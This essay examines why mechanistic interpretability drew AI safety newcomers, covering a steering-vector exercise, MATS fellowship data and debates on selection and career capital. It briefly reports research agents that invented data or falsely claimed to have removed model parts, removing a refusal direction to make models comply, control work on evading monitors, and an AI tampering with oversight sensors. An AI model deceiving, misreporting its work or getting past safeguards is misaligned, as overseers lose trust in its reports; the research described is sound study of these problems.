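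Nanda's advice on pace shows how short the feedback loops can be. He suggests making a new plot every few minutes, looking for a quicker alternative before starting any experiment longer than half an hour, and changing approach after two hours without learning anything. In an earlier guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, he praised the field's feedback loops and advised beginners to spend at least a third of their time writing code and exploring models. Nanda recruits for the field and admits he is biased in its favour, but anyone with a laptop can check how long these experiments take.

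### An example: making a model write more happily

A first experiment can need very little. For example, one exercise in the 2025 guide is to find a pattern in GPT-2 Small's activations that corresponds to happiness, then use it to change what the model writes.

The beginner first writes a short program that uses a larger language model's API (its interface for other software) to generate 32 happy texts and 32 sad ones.

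Next, the beginner runs all 64 texts through GPT-2 Small. The model splits each text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in 12 layers. For each token, it keeps a list of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The beginner records this list at a middle layer and averages it separately over the happy texts and the sad texts. The averages should leave out each text's first token, because its values are often unusually large and would distort the result.

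Subtracting the sad average from the happy one gives another list of 768 numbers:

v = (average for happy texts) − (average for sad texts)

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as ordinary English grammar, should mostly cancel out. This leaves a steering vector, a direction the beginner can use to push the model towards happier writing.

The beginner then gives GPT-2 Small some new prompts. As the model generates text, the program changes the residual stream at the middle layer from h to h + αv, where α sets the size of the change. A small α may have no visible effect and a large one can turn the text into nonsense, so the beginner should try several values. Finally, a larger language model rates how happy each response seems, and the beginner compares the ratings with those for responses generated without the vector.

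If the ratings rise, adding the vector made the writing happier. That doesn't show that the vector represents happiness, since almost any large change to a model's activations will affect its output. A good check is to add a random vector of the same length. Researchers published a method for making models forget dangerous knowledge, and the method seemed to rely on a meaningful vector until others found that a random one worked just as well. Another check is to compare steering with prompting, because a steering vector has little practical use if asking for cheerful text works better.

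The exercise teaches a beginner to make a dataset, use an API, read and change activations, and tune an experiment. Feedback on these skills is fast, because the beginner can see whether the code runs and whether the ratings rise. The exercise also introduces the harder skill of noticing when a result doesn't support the conclusion, which Nanda thinks takes much longer to learn.

### From an exercise to a paper

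Nanda's guide has three stages, and the last leads into the kind of project that fellows do at MATS:

| Stage | Time | What the beginner does |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the basics | Up to a month of full-time work | Tutorials, some reading and exercises like the one above |
| Mini-projects | Two to four weeks | Throwaway projects of one to five days each |
| Research sprints | One to two weeks each | Projects with more attention to the choice of question and the write-up |
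| Full project | 12 weeks in Nanda's MATS stream | A paper, usually with a partner |

Fellows in Nanda's stream used a technique much like the happiness exercise to study why models refuse harmful requests. They found a direction in the activations of open models that controls refusal, and showed that removing it makes the models comply. Several frontier labs followed up on the work. Nanda now recommends it as a mini-project. A beginner can repeat the experiment on a new model with the original data, or try the harder task of applying the method to another concept.

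Researchers spend much of the extra time in a longer project deciding what to investigate and ruling out other explanations. Nanda estimates that they often spend more than half of a project working out what is happening and what their plan should be. He advises them to drop the project after any sprint unless it is going very well.

Short feedback loops are most valuable here because they leave time to try another idea when one fails. A fellow who abandons an idea after a two-week sprint still has ten weeks left. If the first informative experiment took two months, the fellow would have to choose well the first time, which is what a beginner is least able to do.

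The first two stages can take two months, so three months is enough for a full project only if the newcomer learns the basics beforehand. Nanda's five-week online phase teaches some of them, and it seems to work even for people with little background in the subject. Halfway through the summer 2025 program, some of his less experienced fellows had helped explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in many other ways.

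The first three months are often enough for a convincing result but not for a finished paper. Fellows in Nanda's stream commonly stay for another 3 to 12 months to finish their paper, and sometimes they write a second.

### How do the other areas compare?

Evals can be just as quick to start. An evaluator can send questions to a model through its public interface and read the answers, without renting a GPU. A beginners' guide from Apollo Research strongly emphasizes playing with models to learn how they react to different prompts. Evals also have ready-made software, such as Inspect, a library from the UK's AI Security Institute. ARENA uses Inspect to teach participants to build a test.

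More realistic evals used to take longer because researchers had to construct a situation in which the model could misbehave, run it many times, and read the transcripts. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to do much of this, so a researcher can test a hypothesis about a model's behaviour in minutes. With a related tool, Bloom, Anthropic built tests for four kinds of behaviour and ran them on 16 frontier models in a few days.

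Interpretability's share of MATS fellows peaked about two years before these tools appeared, so newcomers then were comparing it with evals that took more work. Even so, more MATS projects in summer 2023 were on evals and demonstrations than on mechanistic interpretability.

Scalable oversight experiments can be short when researchers use small models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, much as people might one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers chose two small open models partly so that experiments would run fast. Two people spent seven days improving methods from earlier research and closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's full potential.

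This problem was unusually convenient because researchers could judge a method by a single number. Anthropic acknowledges that most alignment problems are less clear-cut. Results from small models may also fail to carry over to large ones. When Anthropic's researchers tried the study's most effective method on Claude Sonnet 4, they found no statistically significant improvement. A newcomer could therefore finish an oversight project on time and still not know whether the method would help with large models.

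Control projects need more preparation. Researchers build a task that gives a model a chance to do hidden damage, have a model attempt the damage, and design a monitor to catch it. Each time they improve the monitor, they have to look for new attacks that could get past it. Each round can be quick once the task exists, but building the task from scratch may take a fellow several weeks.

Theory requires no computing, but it has the slowest feedback. Theorists can't run an experiment and learn the same day that an idea is wrong, so their progress depends on proofs, counterexamples and criticism from other people. They also rely heavily on choosing good questions, the skill that takes longest to learn. Yet the first MATS program gave its fellows only two months for original work in theory. A program can fit a slow subject into a short period if it accepts less certain results.

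MATS also gives fellows in every subject the same amount of time, and in winter 2024–25 more of them worked on oversight and control than on interpretability. The program's length may make interpretability more attractive, but it doesn't rule out other subjects.

### What remains distinctive

Interpretability differs from evals mainly in letting a newcomer quickly test what causes a model's behavior. If an eval shows that a model lies in certain situations, an interpretability researcher can propose an internal cause, alter it, and see whether the lying stops. Tan's *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* calls the field a "dream problem" for AI research agents for reasons that also help human beginners: its experiments run entirely on computers, researchers can test many of its claims causally, and the tools already exist.

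The difference is one of degree, because changing a prompt can also show what causes a behaviour. Nanda supervised a project on apparent self-preservation in frontier models that began with simple methods like this and never needed more complicated ones.

Interpretability researchers can also learn from models that would be useless for many evals. GPT-2 is too weak to be dangerous, so testing it for dangerous capabilities would reveal almost nothing. But researchers studying two-layer models discovered induction heads, components that help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. They later found induction heads in models with 13 billion parameters. Being able to work with small models made interpretability a practical choice for someone with a small budget and no connection to a frontier lab.

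That advantage has weakened as well. The easiest three-month projects of 2023 would contribute less today. Nanda no longer recommends studying tiny models trained on artificial tasks, because he doubts that more detailed findings about them will apply to real models. He has also become less enthusiastic about projects that merely identify which parts of a model perform a task. Researchers have now done this many times, so a new project has to use the finding to reveal something less obvious.

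### Has interpretability kept its advantage?

AI agents can now do many of the exercises that made interpretability easy to enter. *You and Your Research Agent*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that the company gave its agent a brief description of an experiment on an image generator. The agent compared the model's activations for smiling and frowning faces, then used the difference to alter new images. This is nearly the same procedure as the happiness exercise. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) presents a workflow that helps coding agents replicate machine learning papers. Replicating a paper is one of the first mini-projects that Nanda suggests.

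Agents have sped up the other areas too. Machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, quoted in Willison (2026), describes getting a first answer to a research question with almost no human effort, where before he might have asked a student to run a quick test. In Anthropic's oversight experiment, nine copies of Claude continued from the human researchers' result and closed 97% of the gap in five more days, for about $18,000.

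In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to reduce problems such as deception and flattery in small open models. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents surpassed the best ideas from experienced human researchers after an average of 6.4 hours, although the humans had no chance to test and improve their ideas. But the agents worked for a week on each of two larger models, which had 32 and 72 billion parameters.

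As experiments get faster, checking them takes up more of a project. Goodfire found that its agents were too optimistic. Some invented data when they couldn't fix a bug, and others accepted an impossibly perfect score that came from an error. Tan reports similar failures, including agents that claimed to have removed part of a model to test its role when their code hadn't removed it.

Checking an agent's explanation against a human expert's may not be enough. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that when agents repeated six published analyses of how models perform particular tasks, apparent agreement with the human explanations hid deeper problems. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents an agent that checks interpretability research by running its code instead of relying on the written report.

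This need for checking may have reversed interpretability's speed advantage over research on training methods in areas where agents can use good tests. Chen and colleagues could score each attempt automatically with public tests for the problem they wanted to fix. An explanation of a model's internal workings has no equivalent score, so a person still has to judge whether it is right and whether it matters.

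Many interpretability projects have also moved to larger and more complicated models. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, but most interpretability methods examine how a model produces one token at a time. Some large models also need several GPUs to run. MATS's computing budget makes such projects possible for its fellows, but the projects are less accessible to people working alone.

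Other interpretability projects have become more like evals, and some in Nanda's stream don't examine a model's internals. His team at Google DeepMind has moved from complete reverse-engineering towards practical aims, and its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest methods first. A project that needs only prompts can be as quick as an eval because the work is much the same.

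Interpretability is still unusually good for testing explanations quickly, but it has probably lost most of its speed advantage over other research areas. That change came too late to explain why interpretability's share of MATS fellows began to fall in 2024, though it could affect what newcomers choose from now on.

### What employers can't see in three months

Short projects also have a drawback for newcomers who want a research job. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Employers reported that three-month projects are often too short for them to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision.

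A mentor's help makes a short project possible, but it also makes it harder to judge how well the fellow works independently. If the mentor suggests the problem and advises each week on what to try next, the fellow mostly shows that they can carry out experiments. It may take a second or third project to find out whether they could choose a good problem alone. This is true in every research area, and judging independence gets harder as coding agents take over more of the work that fellows used to do themselves.

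Some employers want to observe candidates for longer. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. Short trials would favour subjects in which a newcomer can get a first result within days, including interpretability and evals.

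## Do quick publications draw people in and decide who stays?

The chance of an early paper probably does more to keep newcomers in interpretability than to attract them to it. Most MATS fellows in 2023 saw their publication record as an obstacle to their careers, and the program's best-known interpretability stream has been very good at producing papers. But some fellows noticed the obstacle only after choosing a subject, and there is no fair comparison of how often fellows in different subjects publish.

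### Why a paper matters to a newcomer

In summer 2023 and the following winter, MATS asked fellows what obstacles they faced to a successful career in AI safety research. Publication record was the most common answer both times. Rocket and colleagues reported that 75% named it at the end of the summer. Over 60% named it at the end of the winter, putting it ahead of funding.

A paper lets people judge a newcomer's abilities without having worked with them. In a 2024 MATS survey of 72 people from its first four cohorts, one former fellow said that the skills and the workshop paper they gained in the program had led directly to a job in AI alignment. Papers were only part of what helped. Asked how MATS had helped them in hiring rounds, 49% mentioned better research or technical skills, and 38% mentioned credentials that employers could easily recognise.

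In summer 2023, more fellows named their publication record as an obstacle at the end of the program than at the beginning. Rocket and colleagues suggest that fellows had underestimated the obstacle, noticed it more once they had dealt with others, or moved towards careers in which papers count for more. Someone who first worries about publishing in August did not choose a research subject in the spring for that reason, but the worry can still affect whether they continue with the subject.

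In the winter cohort, the number who named publication record fell during the program. MATS thought these fellows had concentrated on publishable projects, while more of the summer fellows had kept changing direction or done work they couldn't publish. Interpretability's share of fellows also peaked that winter, which fits the idea that it leads to a paper sooner. But MATS didn't compare research areas, and the cohorts differed in other ways. For example, 28% of the winter fellows had a PhD or were studying for one, up from 23% in the summer.

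Rocket and colleagues expected fellows to turn their projects into "what are usually their first publications" only during the four-month extension that followed the program. A fellow who wanted a paper had to get into the extension or find some other way to keep working. In summer 2023, 33 of the 60 fellows applied for the extension and MATS accepted 25, based mainly on their mentors' endorsements, the grades on their research plans, and whether they had found outside funding. Working on a subject that gives early signs of success helps fellows get at least the endorsements and the funding.

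### Do interpretability fellows publish more often?

In August 2025, Neel Nanda told potential applicants that all recent fellows in his stream had published their project as a co-first-author paper at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the leading machine learning conferences. Applicants worried about their publication record could find that very attractive.

The stream's format partly explains the result. Fellows work in pairs and share first authorship, so four papers are enough to give eight fellows a first-author paper each. Many also stay for an extension to finish the work. Nanda didn't say how many cohorts "recent" covers, and in the same announcement he made the weaker claim that the typical fellow publishes at least one such paper. By then he had supervised more than 30 MATS papers in three years, and 15 papers at top conferences, so at most about half of the MATS papers had reached one.

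The figures for MATS as a whole measure different things:

| Group | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda's stream, recent fellows as of August 2025 | All | Fellows with a co-first-author paper at a top conference |
| Alumni of the first four MATS cohorts, surveyed in 2024 | 68% | Respondents who had published any alignment research |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 77% | Fellows whose mentors thought they could get a first-author paper into a top conference within a year |
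| All MATS fellows before summer 2026 | More than 150 papers by 446 fellows | Papers with at least one fellow among the authors |

Counting toward the 68% is much easier than meeting Nanda's standard, because the most common type of publication was a LessWrong post. People working on theory, evals or interpretability can all write one, and nobody has to review it first. Only 46% of alumni answered the survey, and those with something to report may have been more likely to reply. Among respondents who had published or expected to, 78% said their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS.

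The 77% is a forecast, but it suggests that fellows in other subjects had good prospects too. Mentors assessed 56 fellows that winter and thought 43 could produce a top-conference paper if they wanted to. About 28 fellows worked on interpretability, so even if mentors said yes to all of them, at least 15 of the 43 worked on something else.

Judging by the last row, Nanda's stream seems to have produced more papers per person than the rest of MATS. When MATS invited applications for summer 2026, it counted about one paper for every three fellows. Nanda's 30 papers were a fifth of the total, but the 50 junior researchers he had mentored by August 2025 equaled only about 11% of all fellows. The comparison is rough because the dates of these counts don't match exactly, and some of Nanda's papers may have come from people who did only the online training.

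Even an exact figure would describe only one unusual stream. Nanda is an experienced supervisor and picks fellows who have already done well in a research sprint, so they would probably publish more than average in any subject. Testing whether interpretability itself leads to more papers would require comparing several mentors in each subject, accounting for how selective they are, and giving every fellow the same amount of time to publish.

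MATS may have the data to answer this question. Its *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a 584-entry tracker of paper and citation counts for each fellow from winter 2023–24 to early 2026. It tests whether anything in a fellow's application predicts publication. MATS expected only a weak relationship because mentors, projects and later opportunities also matter. Sorting the same records by research subject would be more useful for this question.

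For now, the main evidence about other subjects comes from examples, which show that work outside interpretability can also lead to a prominent paper. The results MATS lists from its summer 2024 cohort include research, accepted by NeurIPS workshops, on how language models trained on user feedback can learn to manipulate and deceive people. Fellows also contributed to a paper on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a judge reach the right answer. The paper won a best paper award at ICML 2024. MATS chose these examples because they were successes, so they don't show how often fellows in those subjects publish.

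### Workshops as a quick route to a first paper

Interpretability researchers also have their own workshops at the big conferences, which are usually easier to get into than the main conferences. Nanda's *Call for Papers Open! Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025* invited papers of up to nine pages or short papers of up to four. Four pages is enough for a single clear result, which is about what a fellow might have after three months. The deadline was August 22, around when summer fellowships end.

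The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) also welcomed papers already under review for the main NeurIPS conference, so a fellow might have a workshop paper to show even if the conference rejected the work. The organisers said they would take a broad view of what counts as progress in the field.

Mechanistic interpretability workshops have become large events. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno proposed a third workshop, for ICML 2026, and reported that more than 600 people had attended the one at NeurIPS. Attendance figures don't measure how hard it was to get a paper accepted. Judging that would require submission and acceptance numbers for 2025 and 2026, along with the same numbers for workshops that take papers on evals, control and oversight.

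The workshops came too late to explain why so many newcomers chose interpretability. The first was at ICML in summer 2024, after interpretability's share of MATS fellows had peaked, and that share fell as the workshops grew. They may have helped people already in the subject stay there, but they didn't stop MATS from moving fellowship places to other subjects.

### How visible results could decide who stays

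John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who mentored at MATS in summer 2023, argued in his late-2024 post *The Field of AI Alignment* that people with quick results can take over a field even if nobody sets out to favour them. He used the example of two hypothetical newcomers who join a program such as MATS.

Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands the problem much better but realises she has made no progress on it, and she moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate. In the same time he gets some small but tangible results and feels he is getting somewhere, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. If Alice had persisted without results, she might have burned out or lost her funding.

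Funders can easily see that a newcomer is making progress on something, but they can't easily measure whether the work makes AI less dangerous. If they fund many newcomers based on visible progress over several years, the field fills with people who work on tractable problems. Wentworth notes that this would happen whether or not the tractable problems are the right ones to work on.

In the rest of the post he goes further and assumes that most of the field is working on problems because they are easy. He compares these researchers to a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He doesn't argue for this claim in the post but refers readers to his earlier writing. The selection model doesn't depend on the claim, so someone who thinks the field has good priorities could still accept it.

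Wentworth's example also comes from outside interpretability. Bob works on debate, a form of scalable oversight, and oversight and control overtook interpretability at MATS in the same winter that the post appeared. Applying the model to interpretability requires assuming that its researchers get visible results sooner than others do. Interpretability's short feedback loops in 2023 make that plausible when the comparison is with theory, but much less so when it is with evals.

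### How much difference could selection make?

An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 50 people start in each of two research areas, and both groups like their area equally. At each of two later stages, such as getting an extension and then finding a job, 60% of the people still in area A continue, but only 30% of those still in area B do.

| | Area A | Area B | Area A's share |
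|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After the first stage | 30 | 15 | 67% |
| After the second stage | 18 | 4.5 | 80% |

Area A ends up with 80% of the people although nobody preferred it. If a share *a* of people continue in one area and a share *b* in the other, each stage multiplies the ratio of people in the first area to people in the second by *a/b*. Here, *a/b* is 2, so two stages turn equal numbers into a ratio of four to one. A smaller difference has much less effect. If 50% of people in area B had continued at each stage, 12.5 would have remained, and area A's share would have been 59%.

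Selection of this kind can't directly explain the high share of interpretability at MATS in winter 2023–24, because that figure counts everyone in the cohort, including people who later left the subject. Selection would have had to happen earlier. For example, people who tried theory on their own and made no progress might have given up before applying, while those who tried interpretability had something to put in their application. That could easily have happened, but MATS's figures don't include the people who gave up.

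Too few people seem to leave AI safety after the program to change the mix of research topics much. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents were still doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. More recently, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. Suppose half of 100 fellows work on interpretability and 80 of the 100 stay in the field. Even if all 20 who leave come from other topics, interpretability's share rises only from 50% to 62.5%.

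These figures may overstate how many people stay, in which case the true effect could be larger. More than half of alumni didn't answer the 2024 survey, and those who had left the field had less reason to. MATS gives a similar warning about its 2025 survey, whose 123 respondents volunteered and were disproportionately engaged or successful.

The figures also don't show when people change subjects within AI safety. Alice would count as one of the 80%, since she moved to governance. Her move would raise interpretability's share of technical researchers, but not its share of the whole field. Moving to interpretability would have raised both. In the 2024 survey, MATS found that many alumni who planned to continue with research were interested in mechanistic interpretability. It didn't report how many of them had started in another subject, so they may have kept the interest they came with.

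MATS's assessments offered some protection against rewarding only visible results. In winter 2023–24, fellows wrote research plans modelled on the application form of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety work. Graders gave up to 20 points for the danger the research addressed, 40 for how the research would reduce it, and 40 for the planned work and its outputs. In principle, Alice could have earned 60 of the 100 points by explaining the danger and how her research would reduce it.

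It is less clear that this made much difference. The summer before, fellows had lost the most marks for how they explained the danger and how their work would help, and some mentors had told them to put their research ahead of the plan. In the winter, 42 fellows applied for money to continue from the Long-Term Future Fund, an outside funder with its own standards, and 30 received it. If the other 12 mostly worked on subjects where results come slowly, that would support Wentworth's model, but MATS didn't report what they worked on.

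### Do newcomers turn away from hard problems?

Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, because he also sees newcomers drift towards easier problems before anyone has had a chance to reward them. He illustrates this with a third newcomer, Carol, who also starts on eliciting latent knowledge. She realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so they would never see evidence that something had gone wrong. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier.

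Wentworth says that Carol flinches away from the harder problem before she has a reason to. She might then add an assumption that makes the problem simpler, say that partial progress is still useful, or hope that near-term AI systems will solve the harder version. He thinks that most often she doesn't think about it at all, because the people around her treat her work as valuable.

This could explain why people choose a subject as well as why they stay. A newcomer to interpretability can examine a small model and find something within a day, so they rarely get stuck at the start. One respondent to the 2024 survey had about ten project ideas and planned to begin with "the quicker, tractable ones". But that person may not have been avoiding harder problems. They wanted their results to be useful to other researchers, and starting with a manageable project is a sensible way to do that.

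Carol's rationalisations are also good reasons. Someone who has thought hard about the alternatives might conclude that partial progress is the best anyone can make, and would explain the choice in the same words as Carol. Wentworth expects people who lose one such argument to find another, so it isn't clear what someone who hadn't flinched could say to convince him.

His explanation of why people flinch is easier to test. He thinks most newcomers come through university clubs and lack the technical training to see a way into the hardest problems, which he believes takes roughly the ability of a physics PhD. If he is right, newcomers with that level of training should choose interpretability less often than others with the same options. A program could check this from its application forms if it also accounted for which mentors were willing to take each applicant.

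In the comments, other researchers disagreed about how common cases like Carol's were. One said that people used to admit that the real problems were too difficult and that they had to earn a living. Another, who had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over two years, thought the vast majority were doing comfortable work with easily recognised results. A third doubted that flinching was common, because the field rewards people who point out new difficulties. This commenter thought about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked useful for the main problem, but said the situation at MATS might be very different. All three were describing people they knew, so they could all be right.

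### Is a preference for quick results a mistake?

People may also stay in a subject with quick results because these are good for science. A researcher who can test an idea in an afternoon finds out sooner when it is wrong. But how much this helps a newcomer depends partly on whether mentors and reviewers value negative results as much as positive ones.

Working on easy problems can also lead researchers to hard ones. One commenter on Wentworth's post compared alignment with the early years of language models, when many researchers dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that avoided the real problem of understanding language. The networks kept improving, and some papers that now look most important attracted little notice at the time. The commenter thought interpretability might turn out the same way or be a dead end.

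Wentworth accepted that progress can be indirect and that most work in any field is poor, but he complained that in alignment even the most popular work is poor. He also asked whether a piece of research would still be useful after people had solved the rest of the problem, since the solution might change much of what the research assumed. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether many small results add up to a solution, and how much time there is for that to happen.

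His selection model can be applied to interpretability, but he was kinder to it than to the rest of the field and did not consider it one of the worst cases. He thought 90% of interpretability work was bad, often because researchers picked problems that were easy to study, but that the pressures influencing which work becomes popular were "not too bad". He thought interpretability researchers might plausibly solve the core problems of alignment if they had about ten times as much time as he expected.

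Both sides can accept that people with early results are more likely to stay. To find out whether this has favoured interpretability, a program would need to record what each person worked on at first, what they worked on a year or two later, and why they switched if they did. It would also need to follow the people who didn't get an extension or a grant. They are the most important group for testing the model and the easiest to lose touch with.

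## Do interpretability skills carry over to other machine learning jobs?

Newcomers who do an interpretability project learn to program neural networks, understand how language models work and test explanations carefully, all of which are useful in many machine learning jobs. They usually don't learn to train large models or work in a large company's code, and frontier labs want engineers who can do both. Some newcomers probably chose interpretability partly because the skills transfer, but nobody has a good estimate of how many. Only a few early MATS alumni reported moving into capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful.

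### The career capital argument

In a 2024 online discussion of why interpretability had become so popular, one participant argued that it prepares people for ordinary machine learning engineering better than any other kind of alignment research does. The participant was confident that a significant fraction of young alignment researchers had chosen mechanistic interpretability partly for that reason.

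A newcomer can't count on finding a job in AI safety, where many fellowships and grants last only a few months. If interpretability skills also qualify them for a well-paid engineering job, they would lose less by failing in AI safety. This could draw them to interpretability even if they hope to stay in the field.

The discussion mixed this claim about newcomers with two claims about frontier labs. One was that labs support junior interpretability researchers because some will later become general engineers. The other was that labs pay for interpretability because the findings help them build better products.

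Each claim could be true without the others. A newcomer could treat interpretability as insurance even if no lab saw it as a way to recruit engineers. One sceptic in the discussion thought it likely that many people used interpretability to build skills before moving to other jobs, but doubted that labs ran interpretability teams to train them.

### What a newcomer learns

Nanda's advice to beginners gives a good idea of the skills interpretability involves. He suggests that they build a small transformer from scratch in PyTorch, a widely used library for programming neural networks, and learn enough linear algebra to reason about a model's activations. He also suggests that they learn to rent and operate a GPU, and to write programs that use one language model to generate data or grade another's answers.

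Beginners also learn techniques specific to interpretability, such as activation patching and sparse autoencoders. In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the answer. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations down into simpler features.

The general programming skills are useful in almost any job that involves language models. The specialised techniques are less useful, because most machine learning researchers try to improve a model's score on some test and rarely look inside it. Nanda estimates that 99% of machine learning research uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Linear probes are an exception. By 2025 they had become a competitive, low-compute way to monitor AI systems for misuse, such as attempts to make biological weapons.

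One interpretability researcher had mixed feelings about whether their skills would transfer. They had learned to avoid fooling themselves, to improvise, and to get a first result worth sharing, usually a single graph, as quickly as possible. But they didn't think they had learned much about training, fine-tuning or evaluating language models, or about writing fast code for large experiments. They also warned that interpretability can become a bubble. They thought sparse autoencoder work done outside a big lab probably interests few people besides other interpretability researchers.

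This is one person's experience, but it suggests that interpretability work builds general research habits more reliably than specific engineering skills. Those habits are valuable, but employers can't easily see them on a résumé.

### What short projects leave out

Because newcomers to interpretability mostly study models that someone else has trained, they learn little about training.

When a model is too large for one GPU, engineers divide the model or its training data among many GPUs, keep the GPUs synchronised and recover when one fails. Beginners who follow Nanda's advice to avoid heavy computing don't practise these tasks. A reader of his guide pointed out that fine-tuning a model across several GPUs teaches practical knowledge that industry employers want.

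Most newcomers also don't learn to work in a large codebase. They can run many interpretability experiments in a notebook, a document that combines short pieces of code with their results. At a frontier lab, hundreds of researchers may share the same code, so an engineer has to understand what other people wrote and make changes that others can maintain. Employers interviewed by MATS Research named working in large production codebases and coordinating across teams as gaps in candidates' skills.

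Nanda thinks the skills he teaches beginners are often enough for an academic lab but well below what most industry labs expect. Weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team at Google DeepMind turns down researchers who seem otherwise promising. If a short interpretability project often isn't enough to get someone onto a lab's interpretability team, it is unlikely to qualify them for a general engineering job there. It could still help them get a job at a smaller company, or add to experience they already have.

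AI coding tools may reduce the value of the engineering that newcomers do learn from interpretability projects, which is mostly writing quick experimental code. Nanda expects AI to automate that kind of code sooner than the design and maintenance of complex software.

Some people do less demanding engineering in a fellowship than in their previous job. When MATS asked alumni in 2024 whether the program had harmed their careers, one thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their previous machine learning job, where the technical problems were harder. The work at MATS was faster and less technically deep. MATS didn't report this person's research area, but the trade-off probably applies to any three-month research project.

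### Would evals or control teach as much?

The career capital argument requires interpretability to teach more transferable skills than the alternatives. It clearly does compared with theory, which a newcomer can study without writing any code. The comparison with other experimental subjects is much closer. This table gives a rough idea of what a short project in each area usually involves, though individual projects vary a lot:

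| Skill | Interpretability | Evals | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch and transformer internals | Central | Often unnecessary | Needed for some monitors |
| Using models through an API | Common | Central | Central |
| Designing fair comparisons | Central | Central | Central |
| Building tasks for AI agents | Occasional | Common | Common |
| Fine-tuning models | Occasional | Occasional | Occasional |
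| Training across many GPUs | Rare | Rare | Rare |
| Working in a large production codebase | Rare | Rare | Rare |

Interpretability is better preparation for a job developing models, because someone can finish an evals project without learning how to program a neural network. But evals and control projects teach people to test language models and the agents built from them. Any company that sells a product based on a language model needs people who can do that, so evals may be better preparation for a job building such products.

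Newcomers can also learn PyTorch and transformer internals without specialising in interpretability. ARENA teaches both before participants choose a final project, so a graduate who later works on AI control still has those skills. One MATS alumnus would have preferred to attend a later cohort because they had since gained more machine learning skills at ARENA.

For a newcomer who mainly wanted a general job at a frontier lab, a safety project that involved training models would have been a better choice than any of these areas. One such project is research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Another participant in the 2024 discussion thought that interpretability appealed to lab leaders much more than philosophical work on alignment did, but much less than this kind of training research. Transferable skills therefore explain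 choosing interpretability over theory better than they explain choosing it over other experimental work.

### Did people with these skills simply choose a familiar subject?

Interpretability researchers may have good job prospects mainly because of skills they had before they entered the field. Someone in the same discussion suggested that people with experience or interest in machine learning might choose interpretability because it is the part of alignment research closest to what they already know.

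Newcomers' later careers can't easily show whether they chose interpretability for its familiarity or for career capital, because both explanations predict that many of them could get other machine learning jobs. Their earlier careers are more informative. Experienced machine learning engineers have the least to gain from skills that qualify people for machine learning engineering. If they choose interpretability more often than physicists do when the same places are open to both, familiarity is probably the better explanation. The opposite result would make career capital more plausible, though physicists might also like interpretability because it resembles natural science.

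Some newcomers doubted that interpretability would help them get other jobs. One recent graduate, who had experience in Python and was keen to work on the field's easier open problems, hesitated to commit because they worried about job security. They saw interpretability as a niche subject that might not help them get a technology job later. Transferable skills can attract people to a field only if they expect employers to value those skills.

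People in other areas think about career capital too. One alumnus in the MATS survey planned to join an Anthropic team that studies model organisms, which are models that researchers give a dangerous trait so they can study it. The alumnus wanted to contribute to useful alignment research, but also mentioned engineering experience at a frontier lab, career capital and savings.

The same survey found that 30% of respondents would have joined MATS without a stipend. They may have been dedicated to AI safety, but people also take unpaid internships because they expect them to help their careers, so this result doesn't show which motive mattered more.

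### Do labs support interpretability to find engineers?

The participant who made the career capital argument thought Anthropic and Google DeepMind liked to sponsor junior interpretability positions and mentoring because the positions fitted the companies' existing recruitment, the companies knew how to judge the work, and they thought their hires were more likely to move to capabilities work later.

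The sceptic was certain that DeepMind did not directly fund Nanda's MATS stream to recruit for capabilities work, and doubted that it hired other interpretability researchers with that in mind. They allowed that the hope of gaining capabilities researchers might help DeepMind's safety team as a whole get funding, though they thought this would mostly be a mistake by the company. They found it more plausible that Anthropic had this hope for interns and junior staff on its interpretability team.

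The first participant then made a weaker claim. They accepted that Nanda had unusual freedom, but thought DeepMind would be less happy to let employees spend time mentoring if the resulting work did not impress other machine learning researchers or show engineering skill. This claim is easier to believe, because it doesn't require anyone at DeepMind to be planning to turn safety researchers into capabilities researchers. Managers may be more likely to approve of work they know how to judge.

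Both sides argued from their impressions of these companies. Records of how often people hired for interpretability later moved to other teams, compared with people hired for other safety work, would be much stronger evidence, though frequent moves would not show that the company had planned them.

### Do labs fund it because the results are useful?

Understanding how a model works could help a lab find and fix inefficiencies. Supporters of this view pointed to Hyena, whose designers drew on interpretability research. Hyena is an alternative to attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words. The computation needed for standard attention grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the computation. Hyena's computation grows more slowly.

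Another participant replied that, as of 2024, interpretability had not led to any major advance in capabilities that would not have happened otherwise. They doubted that Hyena was an important improvement, because most proposed replacements for attention disappoint. They also thought that steering models with sparse autoencoders had no clear advantage over other steering methods.

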